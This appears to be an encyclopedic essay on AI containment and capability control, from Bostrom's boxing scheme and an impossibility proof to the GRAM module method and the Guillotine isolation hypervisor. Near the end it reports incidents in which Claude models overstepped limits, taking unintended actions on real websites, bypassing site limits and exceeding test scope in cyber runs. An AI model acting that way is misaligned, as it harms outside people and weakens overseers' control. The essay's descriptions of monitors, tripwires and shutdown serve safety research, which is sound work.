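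Babcock and colleagues also sorted measures by how much they burden developers. Light containment adds little burden and includes ordinary software isolation or an off switch within reach. Medium containment causes noticeable delays or inconvenience, as specialised hardware might. Heavy containment severely limits the AI's usefulness or the researchers' work. Examples include allowing only a few yes-or-no answers and putting the data centre somewhere very hard to reach. Earlier writers had concentrated on heavy measures because they assumed a superintelligence. Babcock and colleagues thought that developers in a race would reject heavy measures for fear of falling behind, and that lighter ones could still reduce the danger from weaker systems.

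The guidelines identify a conflict between the two halves of Bostrom's scheme. Keeping psychology and personal information away from an AI makes it harder for the AI to manipulate its keepers. But to learn human values, an AI needs information about what people want, and some of that information would help it manipulate them. Teaching it those values more effectively therefore weakens the protection that comes from withholding information.

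This research also changed the purpose of confinement. Babcock and colleagues agreed that containment is "not a long-term solution" and treated it as a way to test an AI while developers improve its goals. They used "boxing", "containment" and "confinement" as synonyms, so their terms no longer kept the 2012 distinction between hardware and information, although physical isolation remained one of their five kinds of mechanism. *Stovepiping and Malicious Software*, a 2018 review, still described the field's language as too underdeveloped for practical use.

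### What a proof can say about containment

If the container works, researchers may still have to decide whether to let the AI inside act on the world. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues proved in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) that no program can make this decision correctly for every possible AI program.

They write *R* for the AI's program and *D* for its input, which describes the state of the world. They call the AI containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict that *R* will harm people, and allows it to act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a test, *Harm*(*R*, *D*), that always finishes and always determines correctly whether running *R* on *D* will do harm.

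The proof uses the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no single program can answer this for every program and input. Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect test for harm would do exactly that:

1. Take any program *T* and any input *I*.
2. Write a new program, *HaltHarm*, that first runs *T* on *I* and then, if *T* stops, does something harmful.
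3. *HaltHarm* does harm if *T* stops on *I*, and does no harm if *T* runs forever.
4. Apply the *Harm* test to *HaltHarm*. Its answer reveals whether *T* stops on *I*.
5. Since *T* and *I* could be anything, the test would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The perfect test therefore can't exist.

The proof concerns prediction and does not address walls, wires or radio, although the paper's title suggests that a superintelligence must be able to escape. Step 3 assumes that isolation works. It requires running *T* by itself to be harmless, and the paper justifies this by saying that a Turing machine, the abstract computer in the proof, has no contact with the outside world. A permanently sealed machine would also fail the paper's definition of containable, because its keepers would be blocking harmless actions along with harmful ones. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that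 complete isolation, for example in a Faraday cage, is possible but would mean losing the AI's benefits.

The proof shows that no general procedure can release every safe program and hold back every dangerous one. Researchers can still judge particular programs, and a cautious checker could release only those it can prove harmless. Such a checker would sometimes hold back a safe program, but it would never have to release a dangerous one. Alfonseca and colleagues expect that in practice an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" will remain. They doubt that formal proofs of safety could cover a superintelligence, because such proofs work only for restricted kinds of program and input.

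The theorem also concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so a program that runs without new input must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself. A much larger computer could in principle find out which, but this hardly helps in practice, since just 300 bits of memory have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Even without the theorem, it would be difficult to predict what a large program will do to a complicated world.

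Alfonseca and colleagues also conclude, for similar mathematical reasons, that no general test can decide whether a program is superintelligent. Bostrom wanted controls in place before an AI reaches that level, so developers who can't be certain when that will happen have to install them early.

### Whether confinement only buys time

Grace objected in *Superintelligence 13* that even a perfect box controls only the AI inside it, so boxing, stunting and tripwires seem merely to stall a superintelligence. While one group confines its AI, a less careful group can build an unconfined AI that overtakes it. On this view, capability control resembles slowing AI research, which helps in the short term but leaves the underlying problem unsolved. A political scientist in the discussion added that people who write about what "we" should do with AI forget that rival states and agencies will take different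 precautions.

Bostrom also regarded confinement as temporary, saying that people can't expect to keep such a genie in its bottle "forever, or even for a short time" (Popular Science, reprinted in Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us*, 2015). In notes on chapter 12 (2020), a reader gives this as the reason the book goes on to discuss how an AI could acquire good values.

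Grace replied that this objection might be too pessimistic. If its owners asked for its help in the right way, a confined AI could be almost as useful to them as an unconfined one that shared their goals. Failing that, it might at least help them reach a more stable situation. Grace cited a scheme by the AI researcher Paul Christiano for safely using an unfriendly AI to solve certain kinds of problem. If that worked, the first group could use its lead to make later AIs safer or to protect itself against careless rivals.

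The reply is plausible for problems whose answers people can check, such as a mathematical proof. It is weaker for the task the objection makes urgent, stopping other groups from building unconfined AI. Advice on that task would concern politics, persuasion and security, where wrong or manipulative answers are hard to recognise and the AI's keepers have the most reason to restrict what it may tell them.

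## Why the words faded while isolation stayed in use, 2022 to 2026

"Physical capability control" seems never to have caught on outside the 2012 paper. Two years later Bostrom was writing about "physical containment", and the engineers who then took up the subject preferred "boxing", "containment" and "confinement". The two broader terms, "motivation selection" and "capability control", lasted longer. "Motivation selection" has mostly given way to "alignment", the present name for making an AI's goals and behaviour match what people intend. "Capability control" is still used, but it has acquired a second meaning.

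### What happened to each term

Two papers from 2025 are good places to look for the phrase, though they can't prove that nobody used it. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a system for isolating dangerous AI models that includes destroying the data centre if necessary. It uses the terms "isolation", "AI confinement" and "sandboxing" (running software in a closed environment where it can't affect anything else). It cites Yampolskiy's article on the confinement problem for earlier work on AI boxes, but cites neither the 2012 paper nor Bostrom's book. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) discusses how governments could shut down AI hardware and also cites neither work.

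Bostrom's terms, "capability control" and "motivation selection", lasted longer among people who had read his book. On the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, Pablo, Leo and MichaelA (2020) define a capability control method as one that restricts what an AI can do. They list Bostrom's four kinds and contrast them with motivation selection. The editors were still revising the entry in March 2022. Encyclopedias also still use "AI capability control" in roughly the old sense, as another name for AI confinement.

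Elsewhere the contrast survived under new labels. Mickens and colleagues argue for supplementing alignment during training with sandboxing while the model is in use. Bostrom divided the problem in much the same way. But "alignment" is the broader term because it covers a system's behavior as well as its motives. That suits language models, which developers train on examples and human ratings without specifying a motive. This may be why the word prevailed, but that is only an inference.

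### The second meaning of "capability control"

Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that capability control should be a separate goal from alignment. They use the term to mean setting hard limits on what a trained model may do, and suppressing or erasing particular abilities so that nobody can draw them out, by accident or on purpose.

They contrast this with alignment, which depends on context. A request that is harmless in a classroom may be dangerous elsewhere, and people have exploited this by presenting harmful requests as educational. Capability control would apply whatever the context. Their example is detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal, which the model should not give to anyone for any reason.

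Siddiqui and colleagues sort the methods into three layers:

- **Data.** Developers filter dangerous material out of the training data, select the data carefully from the start, or generate artificial data. Filtering has to catch almost everything relevant, and a model may still work out harmful information from harmless sources.
- **Learning.** Developers train the model to refuse certain requests, or try to make it forget what it has learned. Refusal training tends to hide an ability without removing it, and "unlearned" knowledge can return.
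- **System.** Filters and monitors around the finished model check what goes in, what comes out and which actions it takes. They leave the ability itself in place.

They recommend using all three layers because each has weaknesses. They also admit that current methods fall short of the absolute prohibition they aim for.

The system layer resembles Bostrom's informational containment, because it controls what passes in and out. The data and learning layers are closer to stunting. None of the three includes the bunker or the Faraday cage, so the hardware half of the 2012 category is gone. The 2012 paper dealt mainly with the danger of what the AI might want, whereas Siddiqui and colleagues are concerned with malicious users and accidental failures.

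Bostrom's complaint that containment makes an AI less useful still applies. Siddiqui and colleagues conjecture that capability control causes most of the performance loss that people usually blame on alignment. They point to models that refuse harmless requests because of safety restrictions rather than an inability to follow instructions. The conjecture remains unconfirmed because developers usually train for capability control and alignment at once and can't easily separate their effects on performance.

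### Knowledge that developers can switch off

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026) shows what the second meaning can involve in practice, under the name "access control". It presents GRAM (Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules), a method that researchers at the company AE Studio developed with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models.

GRAM adds small groups of extra neurons to each layer of a language model, with one group, or module, for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on a virology text, it uses its general neurons and its virology module to predict the next word. The training process then updates mainly the virology module, and sometimes freezes the general neurons, so knowledge of virology collects in that module. Developers can later delete the module from the public version of the model and keep it in the version for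 a vetted laboratory.

The first test used a model with 26 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. The researchers trained it on two million artificial children's stories labelled with 48 topics, and gave each of four topics its own module. Without a topic's module, the model performed almost exactly like one never trained on stories about that topic.

The second, more realistic test used an 800-million-parameter model trained on about 16 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of general text, code and scientific papers, plus roughly 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. Deleting a module removed the ability nearly as well as leaving the material out of training, and general performance stayed close to that of a model trained on everything. Further training on harmful material did not easily restore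 the ability, but it readily did when the researchers had instead used an unlearning method on a finished model for comparison.

Four modules that can each be switched on or off give 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model from one training run, while filtering would need 16 runs. GRAM also did better than filtering when the researchers removed the labels from half the data, which matters because nobody can label a real training set perfectly.

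The researchers then trained seven models with between 50 million and 5 billion parameters, and removing a module had a greater effect on the larger models. They measured the effect by finding how far through training an unrestricted model of the same size had reached the same performance. A score of 0.5, for example, means that the restricted model does as well as the unrestricted one did halfway through training. This measure is relative, and in absolute terms the larger models were still better than the smaller ones at the subjects they were supposed to lack.

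Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* adds further cautions. The tests measured how well models predict text, not how much they would help someone carry out a task. Nobody has tried GRAM on the largest models, and Anthropic has not used it in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will. Some dangerous knowledge may be so entangled with ordinary knowledge that no method can separate the two.

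Like stunting, GRAM limits the resources an AI can use to think. But Bostrom's examples, such as slow hardware or little memory, would weaken the AI at everything, while GRAM is meant to remove knowledge of one subject without affecting the rest. GRAM is also reversible, which suits a company with both trusted and untrusted customers. It looks much weaker as protection against a superintelligence with its own aims, which might reconstruct the missing subject from general science or do harm by means nobody had thought to put in a module.

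### The 2012 assumptions and current systems

The 2012 paper assumed that an AI's background knowledge would sit in a separate store that people could attach or remove. In an ordinary language model, knowledge is spread through the parameters, so people can't simply remove it. GRAM recovers a little of the separation the paper assumed. Developers also connect models to databases, and Mickens and colleagues describe services that look up relevant passages and add them to a user's question. Disconnecting the database is easy, but the model keeps whatever it learned in training.

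The paper also assumed an AI on a single machine in a limited space. Mickens and colleagues describe a modern model service as a distributed system, which may run several copies of a model at once, with ordinary processors distributing requests among the specialised chips that do most of the computation. A bunker around one machine would hold only one copy. A secure building around an entire data centre still makes sense if every copy is inside it.

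Another assumption is that people can still switch an AI off, which depends on where it is running. Barnett and colleagues consider it fairly straightforward to shut down AI systems that exist only in data centres. Shutting down a system that had spread across personal computers would be much more difficult and might not be technically feasible. Even in the easy case, turning off a popular model has a commercial cost because it cuts off the company's customers. Resetting has also become less useful, because it can return a model to an earlier state but can't undo what the model has already done on somebody else's website.

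This last problem arises because current systems do more than answer questions. According to Mickens and colleagues, a model may send its output to networks, storage devices or, in industry, physical machinery. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, which did not involve a robotic arm. The 2012 ban on manipulators would also need to cover ordinary web tools to have the same effect today.

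In the 2012 paper, keepers could decide who questioned the Oracle AI and could examine its answers. A public model has too many users for keepers to do this. Anthropic trains its models to refuse harmful requests and uses automatic classifiers to screen what users send and receive. Some users are themselves dangerous, whereas the paper was more concerned with protecting the people who read the answers.

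### Isolation under other names

These changes make the bunker a poor model for a public service, but they haven't ended interest in physical barriers. Mickens and colleagues designed Guillotine with distributed services in mind. It is a hypervisor, a layer of control that sits between a program and the hardware. The model would run on its own processors, separate from those that supervise it, and every exchange with the outside would pass through channels that the supervisors could watch and close. Physical fail-safes would provide a further defence if the other layers failed. The design has six levels of isolation:

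| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| Standard | The model sends and receives information under normal supervision |
| Probation | The system restricts inputs or outputs, or keeps more detailed records |
| Severed | The model loses all its channels but stays powered so that people can examine it |
| Offline | Everything loses power, and switches disconnect the cables reversibly |
| Decapitation | The disconnection damages the cables, so people must replace them by hand |
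| Immolation | Fire, flooding or another physical method destroys the installation |

The last level has the same purpose as the explosives in the 2012 paper, but Mickens and colleagues give more thought to who controls it. Any three of the system's seven administrators can tighten the isolation, but at least five must agree to relax it. If a model won over four of them, those four could not relax its isolation, and the other three could still tighten it. The supervising processors and the control console also exchange regular signals, and the system goes offline if the signals stop.

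All this machinery fits poorly with the 2012 paper's advice to prefer inert precautions to clever ones. It also relies on a detector that recognises misbehaviour in time, and Guillotine largely leaves the design of that detector to others. Mickens and colleagues acknowledge that their discussion is speculative. They expect the system to make models more expensive to run, so they want the law to require it for the most dangerous models and to reduce the legal liability of companies that comply.

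Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute ask what governments would need to halt dangerous AI development together. Their list includes gathering AI chips into a small number of registered data centres, inspecting the sites, and installing switches that can disable the chips. They see no technological obstacle to data-centre controls, but consider controls built into the chips themselves far from ready. Moving the chips into known places would partly restore the 2012 assumption that people know where the AI is. But governments, and not only the people who built the AI, would have the authority to shut it down.

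Laboratories usually say "sandbox". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic classifier that watches for attempts to leave a test environment and for unexpected internet access, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Bostrom would have called this a tripwire. Anthropic also checked records of recent internal tests and found that staff had set up some sandboxes incorrectly, but none of these faults had harmed outside systems.

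Anthropic went further in October 2026, after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and the behaviour much less serious than incidents it had reported in July and September, but it still cut live web access for internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). According to Newsradio 95 WXTK's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026), the company extended an existing cutoff to all internal evaluations until its monitoring can reliably detect such behaviour.

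The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also changed its practice. It had deliberately allowed internet access while testing the cyber skills of Claude Mythos 5 with the model's usual cyber safeguards turned off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says internet access was standard in the institute's cyber testing at the time but no longer is.

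Both decisions follow the same reasoning as the 2012 paper's read-only copy of the internet, but they are much narrower. They apply only to tests, and Anthropic's is meant to be temporary. Removing a connection counts as a physical measure only if engineers do it in the hardware, since a software block is part of the sandbox.

### Possible reasons for the decline

Nobody seems to have explained in print why "physical capability control" fell out of use, so any account of the reasons is an inference.

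The term may have faded partly because the 2012 paper judged physical measures easy but insufficient, which would have given researchers little reason to specialise in them. That can explain why people wrote less about bunkers, but not why they changed the name. Bostrom was just as doubtful about boxing, and that word is still familiar.

Bostrom had dropped the phrase by 2014, years before companies offered language models to the public. Networked deployment is therefore unlikely to be why it faded, even though deployment undermined many of the paper's assumptions. Deployment probably helped keep the phrase from coming back, since developers whose products need the web have little use for a term that suggests disconnecting those products.

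Competition from other words fits the dates better and is probably the main reason. "Boxing" was shorter and already popular in 2012. "Confinement" and "sandbox" came from computer security, so engineers knew them before they became interested in superintelligence. The reading list in *Guillotine* is consistent with this explanation, since it leads to Yampolskiy and not to the 2012 paper. The 2012 phrase also made most sense beside its partner, "epistemic capability control", and once Bostrom had reorganised the scheme there was no reason to keep either.

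The word "capability" changed meaning too late to have started the decline, but the change would make the term difficult to revive. In 2012 the word covered anything an AI could do to the world, including with an arm or a radio signal. Machine-learning researchers now use it mostly for a model's skills, such as writing code or answering questions about virology. Mickens and colleagues use it in a third sense, taken from operating-system design, to mean permission to use a particular device. Someone who first saw "physical capability control" in 2026 could reasonably take it to mean limiting a robot's skills.
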